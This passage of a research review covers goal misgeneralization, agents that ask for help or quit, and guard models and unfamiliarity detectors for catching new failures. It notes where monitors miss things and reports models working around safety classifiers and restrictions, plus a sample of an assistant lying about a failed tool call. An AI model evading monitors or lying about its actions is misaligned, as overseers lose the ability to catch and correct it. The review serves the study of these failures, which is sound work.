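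Judging monitors by whether they catch the model's errors is the better test wherever someone can say what the correct output was. By that test, failing to flag the image captions is a fault only if the language model gets them wrong. The test is harder to apply to the coffee robot because its designers never decided how bad breaking the vase would be. They therefore have no labeled errors to test a monitor on, and a sign that the situation is new may be the only warning they can get.

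## Whether an agent can notice that its goal is in question

A CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end can't tell from its training whether the goal is to reach the coin or the end wall. It could avoid running past a moved coin if it noticed the change and asked someone who knew the goal. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether standard scores of uncertainty and unfamiliarity would make it ask in time.

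### Help with single steps

The researchers trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on levels where the coin had been moved. At each step, a score determined whether the first agent or the expert chose the action for that step only. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and any other outcome, such as hitting a monster or running out of time, earned 0. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

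Any method does well if it asks the expert often enough, so the researchers compared the methods' average rewards at equal rates of asking. They didn't assign a value to the expert's time.

Five of the scores came from the agent's action probabilities. The agent asked for help when its highest probability or highest logit was low, when the action it had sampled had a low probability or a low logit, or when the entropy of its probabilities was high. All five are based on the assumption that an agent in an unfamiliar situation will be unsure what to do. The thresholds were percentiles of the scores in ordinary levels.

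All five scores led to higher rewards than the agent earned alone, even when it asked for help very rarely, and they did about equally well. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the far wall and rarely when it encountered the coin. It apparently became unsure only when the level didn't end as usual, after it had already made the mistake that the help was meant to prevent.

The rates of asking also show that the scores responded little to the shift. By definition, a threshold at the 20th percentile makes the agent ask in 20% of steps in ordinary levels. In levels with moved coins, it also asked in almost 20% of steps, and the rates matched at other percentiles too. By this measure, the scores did no better than guessing at detecting the shift. The measure is strict, since most steps in a level with a moved coin look ordinary, but the result fits the finding that the coin itself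 rarely triggered a request.

### Asking at random

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new input by its distance from the center. They applied it to the screen image and, separately, to the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. With the image, it barely outperformed the action scores, perhaps because the coin covers few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. It did clearly better with the activations.

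Neither version clearly beat asking the expert for help with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation. Asking at random did significantly better than all five action scores and about as well as the anomaly detectors. The researchers suspect this is because random requests come throughout the level, so the expert can guide the agent before it passes the coin. The detector that used internal features also triggered requests throughout the level, but the researchers found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level.

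The expert knows where to go, so replacing almost any of the agent's steps with the expert's is likely to help. An agent that uses a detector to decide when to get the expert's help may therefore do better than an agent with no help, but this is only weak evidence that the detector works.

### Whether the agent represented the coin

To see how much room for improvement there was, the researchers trained two more policies directly on levels with moved coins, which designers usually can't do because they don't have the deployment situations in advance. At each step, these policies chose between the agent's action and the expert's. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

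| What the policy received | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The policy given the image consistently deferred to the expert when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy given internal features deferred near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether and how far to jump. The coin was often on a ledge, so deferring there was an excellent strategy even for a policy with no information about the coin.

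Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features didn't represent the coin. During training, running to the right always earned the reward, so the network could succeed without encoding the coin separately. If they are right, no detector that uses only those features can detect that the coin has moved. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had the same problem with dogs.

The inference is plausible but indirect. The ledge strategy worked so well that training put little pressure on the policy to use a faint signal of the coin's position, even if the features contained one. A more direct test, which the paper doesn't include, would train a classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is on the screen, much like the oracle test for image detectors. The paper also used features from only the second-to-last layer, and earlier layers may retain more information about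 the coin.

Some agents that learn the wrong goal still respond to the right one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese placed anywhere in a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner of a maze. It found that the agent pursues multiple goals, and in some mazes ignores the cheese and heads for the corner. An agent that pursues cheese even some of the time must represent it somehow. So a little variety in training might leave the agent with a representation that a detector could use, even when it is too little to teach the agent the intended goal.

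### Handing over for the rest of the level

Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up with Czempin and others on CoinRun and the cheese maze. When the agent asked for help, the expert took over for the rest of the level. The baseline chose at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand it to the expert. Deep-SVDD and an ensemble did no better than this baseline in CoinRun. The two best methods were simple. One asked for help when the agent's highest action probability was low, and the other asked with a fixed probability $q$ at every step.

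The second method is the same rule that served as the random baseline in the earlier experiment. But when the handover is permanent, the rule works like a timer, because the chance that the agent has asked by step $t$ is

$$1 - (1-q)^t$$

With $q$ at 0.5%, this is 39% after 100 steps and 92% after 500. An agent that gets the coin finishes the level, so the agents still running after a long time are mostly those that missed it. A permanent handover probably also explains why the highest action probability did better than before, because even when the request comes late, at the far wall, the expert has the rest of the level to go back for the coin.

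Plaut points out that the timer works only because pursuing the wrong goal in CoinRun is harmless. If touching the wall killed the agent, the timer would usually go off too late. He suggests making this change to the game in future tests. He describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

### When the problem is skill

Detectors that use an agent's own features look better in robotics, where the usual worry is that an unfamiliar situation will make the robot fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) predicts failure from a series of unfamiliar observations and high uncertainty about the next action. It needs only a few successful runs and no examples of failure. It measures unfamiliarity in the policy's own features because anomalies there predict failure better than anomalies in the raw observations. *InFeR* (2025) reports that detectors built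 into a navigation policy outperformed separate ones.

These results are consistent with the failure in CoinRun. A policy's features tend to leave out whatever doesn't affect how it acts. This helps when predicting whether a robot will fumble, because new wallpaper then causes no alarm. In CoinRun, the agent could still do what it had learned to do, but the features left out the one change that mattered. Current benchmarks may not reveal this problem. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), for example, cites sensor malfunctions, disturbances and slow changes in the environment as its motivation.

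Designers can also train an agent to ask for help. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns to recognize and avoid irreversible states, such as one where a robot arm has pushed an object off the table, and asks for help if the agent enters one. This agent can learn from getting stuck during training. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for the harder case, in which the agent never interacts with an expert in training and has to cope with new conditions in testing.

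### A guarantee for agents that ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows when asking a mentor is enough to avoid catastrophe (irreparable harm), assuming the agent recognizes unfamiliar situations perfectly.

At each of $T$ steps, the agent receives an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe. The agent never observes payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor. The chance of getting through all the steps is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is how far its chance falls short of the mentor's:

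$$R_T = m_1 m_2 \cdots m_T - p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T$$

where $p_t$ is the agent's payoff at step $t$ and $m_t$ is the payoff of the mentor's action. This is a much stricter standard than a low average loss. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk at each step has a low average loss, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 37%.

The agent also needs some way to apply what the mentor shows it to other inputs. The paper assumes what it calls local generalization. If $\pi^m(x')$ is the mentor's action for input $x'$, using that action for another input $x$ costs at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two:

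$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|$$

This assumption isn't enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections and chooses the right action in each one independently. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, the agent asks the mentor at most 1,000 times, and $L$ is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about 450,000 steps wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps is about 1 in 77,000.

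The guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard setting, where mistakes aren't catastrophic. To limit the number of mistakes, the algorithm gives each candidate policy in the class a weight and lowers the weight of those whose actions differ from the mentor's. The agent normally follows a policy chosen according to these weights, but sometimes asks the mentor at random so that it keeps learning. To limit how bad each mistake can be, it also asks whenever the mentor has never shown the proposed action for an input close enough to the current one.

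If the input has $n$ dimensions, regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of requests grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both the total regret and the share of steps with a request go to zero, but much more slowly when $n$ is larger. For a million steps, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and requests in 10% of steps when $n$ is 1, and a regret of 0.52 and requests in 72% of steps when $n$ is 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the result supports the general idea better than it supports any particular system.

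The CoinRun experiments show how local generalization could fail in practice. Suppose the agent measures distance with features that omit the coin. Then a screen with the coin just behind the agent is at distance zero from an otherwise identical screen without the coin, so the assumption implies that the mentor's action for one is just as good for the other. That is false, because the mentor would turn back for the coin. The paper notes that the agent doesn't need to know which features satisfy the assumption, but its distances must still be based on features that do.

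A useful agent must get something done as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to agents that have to earn reward in a world where some changes are permanent. It compares the reward the agent earns with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier work asked only whether the agent did as well as possible from wherever it had ended up. By that measure, an agent that chose "Hell" in the Heaven or Hell problem would count as a success, because no later action could have done better.

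### Learning when to abstain without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or slow. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only abstain or commit, which means following its existing policy. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited, and the agent can find out the reward for committing only by committing.

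In the model, one point, the origin, is fully familiar, and committing there earns a positive reward. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so it can't drop suddenly.

Many learning algorithms begin by trying every action at least once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can be disastrous here, because an agent that always commits on the first step can have an infinite expected loss if very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite.

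Caution doesn't work in every case either. Suppose that all the inputs lie at distance $T$, and that the reward for committing is either 1 everywhere or $1 - L\|x\|$. Both possibilities give a reward of 1 at the origin. If the agent ever commits, it may lose $LT - 1$ in a single step. If it never commits, it may give up a reward of 1 at every step, or $T$ in total. The agent can't learn which case it is in from its earlier experience near the origin, just as the coffee robot can't learn what a vase is worth from clear counters.

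Between these extremes, the agent can explore where its mistakes are affordable. The proposed algorithm always abstains on inputs farther from the origin than $\ln T$. It divides the rest of the space into small bins and commits in each bin until the observed rewards show, with high confidence, that committing there does harm. For a million steps, the radius is about 13.8, so with $L = 1$ no single mistake inside it can cost more than about 14. (Bins at the edge stick out very slightly.)

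If $\bar\nu(R)$ is the chance that an input lies at least $R$ from the origin, and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the rewards, the expected total regret is at most of order

$$T\,\bar\nu(\ln T) + (L+\sigma^2)\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,T^{1-1/(n+2)}$$

Regret here is how much less reward the agent gets than if it had always made the better choice. The first term is the reward the agent gives up by abstaining outside the trusted region, and the second is the reward it loses while learning inside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per step goes to zero, though possibly very slowly. With two-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the trusted region contains about 600,000 bins, so the agent would have little evidence about most of them unless its inputs were concentrated in a few.

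This approach has an advantage over a detector with a fixed threshold, because the agent can discover that its policy still works on moderately unfamiliar inputs and keep using it. But the agent needs to observe a correct reward after committing. The coffee robot's designers never specified a reward for breaking a vase, so the robot could break one and learn nothing from it. The assumption of gradual change is also doubtful here, because a vase changes only a small part of the image but may change most of what matters.

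Liaw and Plaut also assume that the inputs come independently from one distribution and that the agent knows $L$ and the noise level. They acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only when the number of steps is fixed, since a long enough run can make up for any finite loss.

### Letting language agents quit

Language agents can already abstain simply by stopping and explaining why. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling agents to do this makes them safer. The tests used 12 models, all now superseded, and 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The users' requests are harmless but leave out something important, and the simulator steers each task toward situations where a wrong guess does damage.

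Each model did every task with each of three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second mentioned only that the agent could quit, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A researcher who knew nothing about the benchmark wrote the third prompt, so it wasn't tuned to these tasks. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

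On average, the third prompt, which gave full instructions for quitting, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Mentioning the option to quit without instructions raised safety by 0.17. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent with no option to quit sent the money to the first address. With the option but no instructions, it recognized the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. With the full instructions, it stopped and asked which address to use.

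The averages combine models that responded very differently. The table compares the third prompt with the one that didn't mention quitting.

| Model | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +1.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | +0.97 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | +0.33 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.04 | +0.03 | 0% |
| Average of six proprietary models | +0.64 | −0.10 | 39% |
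| Average of six open-weight models | +0.15 | +0.04 | 10% |

Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average, partly because the open-weight models rarely quit and became slightly more helpful. For the proprietary models, it fell by about 0.10, which is still a loss worth accepting for a 0.64 gain in safety.

Some of the safety gain follows from the scoring, because an agent that quits before it does anything risky gets the full 3 points. Most models' helpfulness scores were only about 1 to begin with, so they couldn't fall much. A larger limitation is that every task involved a risky ambiguity, so the experiment can't show whether an agent that quits 72% of such tasks would also quit many ordinary ones. The paired tasks in *AgentAbstain* test this better. Plaut also notes that the improvement might come from any prompt that stresses safety, with or without an option to quit, and plans to test this.

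The Bitcoin agent had an advantage over the CoinRun agent because it had read both addresses and recognized that they conflicted. It needed only an instruction to act on that conflict. But the ambiguity was in the user's request, where the agent could read it. A model that learned the wrong goal in training may find nothing ambiguous in its situation, in which case an instruction to quit when unsure would not make it stop.

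## Adding an unfamiliarity detector to a safety classifier

Because a model may not stop when it should, developers also run separate monitors on its conversations. A common kind is the guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a conversation is safe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well guard models recognize kinds of misbehavior missing from their training, and whether adding an unfamiliarity detector helps. Adding a detector helped modestly, but the most useful one also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language.

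### Two questions about one conversation

A guard model classifies whether a conversation is safe, while an OOD detector estimates whether it is unlike the training data. Suppose every function call (a request to an outside tool) in the guard's training data succeeded, and all those conversations were labeled "safe". After deployment, a call to a to-do list fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard may have learned that conversations with function calls are safe, so it lets this one pass. A detector might flag the conversation because the error message is new, but it has no information about whether lying is wrong.

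The simplest way to combine them would be to flag a conversation if either component objects. Feng and colleagues instead add the two scores and apply one threshold:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is necessary because Mahalanobis distances in these experiments were typically between 50 and 100, while the guard's raw scores were much smaller. If $\lambda$ is too large, the distance outweighs the guard's score. The researchers chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and used no examples of new failures to set it.

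When the guard score and the weighted distance are added together, moderate values of both can be enough for a flag. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 10, a conversation with a guard score of 4 and a distance of 70 scores 11, so the monitor flags it. But if the guard score is wrong and very low, it can cancel out a large distance. With a guard score of −5, even a distance of 100 gives a total of only 5, so the monitor doesn't flag the conversation.

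### A benchmark of withheld failures

Existing guard models have trained on vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a deliberately narrow dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has 85,164 labeled conversations for this purpose. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. One language model wrote responses with a specified level of harmful intent, and another scored how harmful they actually were.

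The training set leaves out seven kinds of failure: jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), two forms of deception about function calls, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery, and attempts to control the user. The prompts for scheming, flattery and control resemble the training prompts, and only the responses are new. For the other four, the prompts are unusual too.

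To check that the failures were missing from training, the researchers had a language model look for each failure's defining feature. It found the feature in at least 92% of every test set and usually in less than 1% of the guard's training conversations, though the training figure was 7.8% for one kind of failure. They attribute most of the matches in training to errors by the checking model.

The underlying models' pretraining data must have covered the seven failures, since the internet contains plenty of flattery and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behavior counts as unsafe mostly from later training. Their results support this, because the guards still did badly on these failures.

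### What the detectors added

The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The guard built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, caught 90.8% of familiar failures. The researchers report that the guard's average recall across the test sets was 38.8%, rising to 45.7% with two detectors added. Excluding the familiar failures from those averages, recall was 31.3% for the guard alone and 39.2% with the detectors.

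| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Familiar failures | Seven new kinds | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 90.8% | 31.3% | 38.8% |
| Ensemble of five guards | 90.3% | 29.5% | 37.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 91.1% | 36.3% | 43.1% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 38.1% | 44.8% |
| Guard + both detectors | 91.1% | 39.2% | 45.7% |

Recall varied widely around these averages. With both detectors, it was about 90% on one new kind of failure and below 1% on another. On three of the seven kinds, no method reached 20%.

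The ensemble used the highest score from its five guards, in the hope that at least one would flag an unfamiliar failure. This didn't help because the guards' scores were highly correlated. If all five have learned that function calls are safe, even the highest score for a harmful call will be low.

The perplexity detector used a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations. It worked best when much of a response was odd and poorly when only a few words were, because it averages over the whole conversation. For example, if a 500-token conversation would normally have a perplexity of 5, but ten of its tokens each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity rises only to 5.6.

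The distance detector used the guard model's own activations. Feng and colleagues found that familiar conversations lay mostly along one line in those activations, running from safe to unsafe. The detector helped least with new failures that also fell near this line. The guard may have discarded differences that the detector needed, as the image classifier did with dogs and cats. But the guard's activations still worked better than those of the original pretrained model, which gave a published average of only 39.4%.

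The researchers also asked instruction-tuned models to rate how well each conversation followed a set of written principles. These ratings caught nothing with five of the six models tested. Safe conversations sometimes got very low ratings too, so no useful threshold would flag only 1% of them.

A guard built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B caught 29.9% of the new failures with both detectors, while a guard about 20 times larger caught 28.5% without them. A small guard with detectors would therefore be a less compute-intensive alternative to a large one, even counting the second small model needed for perplexity. But the result didn't hold for the Gemma models. The smallest Gemma guard caught 27.4% with both detectors, compared with 32.9% for the largest alone. Adding both detectors to the largest Gemma guard raised its catch rate by less than half a percentage point, and the researchers suspect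 they trained that guard with unsuitable settings.

The advantage also depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. When the threshold flagged at most 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, the detectors raised the published average by only one to two points.

### False alarms on harmless Swahili

The 1% limit applies only to familiar safe conversations. To test unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false positive rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

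The detector worked as intended here, since the conversations were unlike its training data. But if Swahili conversations made up 1% of harmless traffic, they would roughly double the number of false alarms.

The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define the distance. The false positive rate fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they verify that the conversations are harmless.

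The mathematics of the distance suggests why so few examples can be enough. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance of the training data in each direction, and English conversations may vary very little in the direction that separates them from Swahili. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ training conversations lie at a distance $D$ in that direction. They raise its variance by about $mD^2/n$, so a similar conversation adds at most about

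$$\frac{D^2}{mD^2/n} = \frac{n}{m}$$

to the squared distance, however far away it is. With 40,000 training conversations and 20 Swahili examples, the limit is 2,000. That is less than the squared distance of an ordinary conversation, which is at least 2,500 if distances start at 50.

This correction also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar. The guard then has to recognize the harm by itself, and the benchmark contains no harmful Swahili conversations to test whether it can. The remaining 7.6% is also well above the intended 1%. Swahili was easy to diagnose, but a developer with real traffic would have to find each harmless kind of unfamiliar input among the flagged conversations before correcting for it.

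### Whether varied training data is enough

A guard trained on more kinds of failure might recognize new ones without a detector. To test this, Feng and colleagues added some of the test sets to the training data and measured recall on the others.

A before-and-after comparison would be misleading because some of the test sets resemble each other. For example, training on one form of deception about function calls helps with the other. The researchers therefore compared two ways of using the same six sets. In one, they trained six guards, each with a different set added to the original data, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the other, they trained a single guard on all six sets together. Both approaches should benefit from the similarity between sets, so if the single guard did better, that would suggest it had learned something more general from the variety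 itself.

With Gemma 2 9B, the single guard did better than the pooled guards by 17 and 23 percentage points on two kinds of failure, but did about the same or worse on the other five. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

The averages over the seven new kinds are more favorable to varied data than that conclusion suggests:

| Model | Original guard | Original guard + both detectors | Six guards pooled | One guard, six added sets |
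|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% | 27% | 34% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31% | 39% | 47% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 33% | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24% | 32% | 42% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28% | 37% | 42% | 42% |

The single guard with more varied training had higher average recall than the original guard with both detectors on all six models. The comparison with the pooled guards puts the single guard at a disadvantage because it could flag only 1% of safe conversations, while the six pooled guards could together flag up to 6% if each flagged a different 1%.

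Some of the improvement comes from similarity between the test sets, and an unforeseen failure might resemble nothing in training. Even the best guard in the table missed almost half of the failures. Still, a developer who can collect more kinds of failure should probably do that before adding a detector. The experiment doesn't show how much a detector would add to a guard that already has varied training, which is the kind most developers have.

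### Guardrails that model only safe use

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can't list every possible attack but can describe normal, safe use. Its system, T3, uses no examples of harm and flags prompts that differ too much from that description.

T3 starts with about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions. Three general-purpose language models convert each prompt into a point in space, placing texts with similar meanings near each other. For a new prompt, T3 measures its position relative to the safe ones, such as whether it falls within the neighborhood of any safe prompt, and how many neighborhoods it falls within. A statistical model fitted to the same measurements of safe prompts then gives the new prompt an unfamiliarity score.

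On six datasets of toxic or hateful text, one version of T3 reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99. On a dataset of offensive social media posts, it could catch 95% of the harmful texts while flagging 2.0% of safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues report that DuoGuard, a specialized guard model, flagged 75.2% and Perspective API, a commercial service, flagged 51.7%. They claim a 37-fold improvement over the best alternative, based on the DuoGuard figure, but the improvement over Perspective API was about 26-fold.

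A more serious problem is that the harmful texts and the safe prompts came from different sources. The harmful texts were often tweets or online comments, while the safe prompts were instructions to an assistant. T3 could do well partly by distinguishing tweets from instructions, and the test included no harmless tweets that would show whether it did.

The same problem affects the paper's claim that T3 works in more than 14 languages after training only on English. The harmful texts were in those languages, but the safe prompts apparently came from the original collection. A detector that flagged everything in Japanese would do well on such a test. The Swahili experiment shows why the test also needs harmless text in each language.

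T3 did less well on other tests. It had the highest AUROC on only two of six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. At a recall of 95%, it flagged 22.2% of harmless prompts that sound sensitive, compared with 43.5% for DuoGuard and 14.8% for Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta.

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 and other methods on HH-RLHF, labeling the responses that human raters preferred as "safe" and the ones they rejected as "harmful". Every method did about as well as guessing. The test was unusually hard because paired responses could differ by a single word and many of the "safe" ones contained profanity. T3 did much better on a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as students' questions, with an AUROC of 0.98, so it can detect at least some harmful requests that seem to be about a harmless topic. Ganguly and colleagues recommend using T3 to screen for unusual prompts and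 a model that can reason about context for cases near the boundary.

Later work also supports combinations. *HoloAegis* (2026) reports that distance-based guardrails matched 7-billion-parameter guard models at detecting toxicity but were worse at judging context. The two kinds of system tended to fail on different inputs. A combination needs this difference, which the ensemble of five similar guards lacked.

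Safe examples alone provide less information than labeled examples of harm. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, convert a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. They group safe inputs into clusters and measure how far a new input is from the nearest cluster. One of their methods compares only the features that safe inputs activate most often, so it ignores any feature that only a new kind of harm activates.

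Across six models, the better of Chen and colleagues' two methods reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.94. Plain Mahalanobis distance came within 0.04 of it on five of the six. A simple classifier trained on labeled unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues argue for using only safe data because such a classifier may fail on new kinds of harm, as the guards in MOOD did.

A developer with a few examples of a new harm may not have to choose between an unfamiliarity detector and a trained classifier. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that small classifiers can learn from very few bad examples if they also have plenty of normal ones. But one of its tasks was spam detection, and the paper warns that success there doesn't guarantee success on new and complex misbehavior.

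### Finding gaps instead of blocking users

False alarms matter less if a detector only decides what people should review. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor uses to keep its guard model up to date. The system measures how far each conversation is in meaning from its ten nearest neighbors in the guard model's training data. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of distances within the training data, the system keeps the conversation for further analysis.

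The system then groups the unusual conversations and sends only groups of at least 30 to human reviewers, who decide whether each one is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in how people use the product, or noise. If it is a new harm, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the company retrains the guard. The system also recalculates its threshold so a category the guard has learned no longer counts as new.

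According to Ming and colleagues, an update takes 16 to 24 hours and about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. These figures measure the whole process, so it is unclear how much the detector contributed. Ming and colleagues also say that new harmful categories are discovered mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed requests to facilitate gambling.

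This arrangement suits harms that recur. Requiring 30 similar conversations keeps the reviewers' workload manageable, but it also means the system won't report a catastrophic failure that happens only once.

### Monitoring compared with fixing the model

Feng and colleagues say that fixing the model would be ideal but often appears extremely difficult compared with monitoring it. They give the example of jailbreaks, where the most promising defenses are separate classifiers, even after years of research on making models themselves resistant.

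Anthropic's recent releases largely support this for misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that refuses only 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system to answer all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a small classifier reads the model's internal activations on every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, adding about 1% to the computation.

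Anthropic also relied on added safeguards to release Fable 5, which it considered too risky to release without them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* presents the model as highly capable and made safe for general use. False alarms were again a drawback, as Anthropic acknowledged that its cautiously tuned classifiers sometimes reacted to harmless requests.

Developers are still working to improve the models themselves, with uneven results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection, in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved its responses to such requests, without retraining or monitoring. *aiXamine* (2026) compared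 many models on tests of resistance to jailbreaks and found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories.

The case for monitoring is weaker when the model misbehaves without an attacker. Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated misbehavior on their honeypot tests by training on ethical advice, whereas detectors in MOOD raised recall on new failures by only 8 percentage points. The two results measure different things, and neither shows how a released model will behave, but they don't suggest that fixing the model is always harder than monitoring it.

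OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents is the largest practical test of this kind. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, written by an OpenAI employee, reports that the company checks 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which has since been superseded. It found agents working around restrictions, but no sabotage or scheming. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months and tens of millions of coding sessions, about 1,000 conversations raised moderately serious alerts, many of them from deliberate tests.

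The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported independently. As one commenter on the post objected, this is a weak test, because employees may miss the same subtle failures as the monitor. The OpenAI researcher replied that testing the monitor against deliberate evasion was a high priority.

Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's monitor both detect harm or misbehavior, not unfamiliarity, so their success is better evidence for monitoring in general than for adding an unfamiliarity detector. A capable general model may already recognize many failures that would be new to a narrowly trained classifier. In *AgentTrust* (2026), handwritten rules judged agents' actions with 48% accuracy on a realistic set of new cases, while a strong general model reached about 84% to 85% and blocked almost no harmless actions.

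How well monitoring works also depends partly on the model's alignment. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, says that Mythos 5.1 showed signs of working around safety classifiers to complete tasks. If a model does this often, its developers can't make up for poor training just by adding another classifier.

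## What each strategy does when an adversary chooses the input

Most of the results so far are averages over inputs that nobody chose to cause a failure, so they are little help in predicting performance when an adversary searches for inputs that fail. A detector with 99.9% recall on random unfamiliar images misses only about one in a thousand, but an adversary who finds one missed image can submit it repeatedly, and the detector will miss it every time.

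Researchers usually study a limited adversary, who starts with an ordinary image and may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so a change of 1/255 is the smallest that a standard image file can record. A detector then counts as wrong on an image if any allowed version of the image fools it:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{1}[x+\delta \text{ is flagged}]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{OOD}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{1}[x+\delta \text{ is accepted}]\Big]$$

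Here $\delta$ ranges over all allowed changes, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Without the two maxima, this is the ordinary average error.

### Detectors fail in both directions

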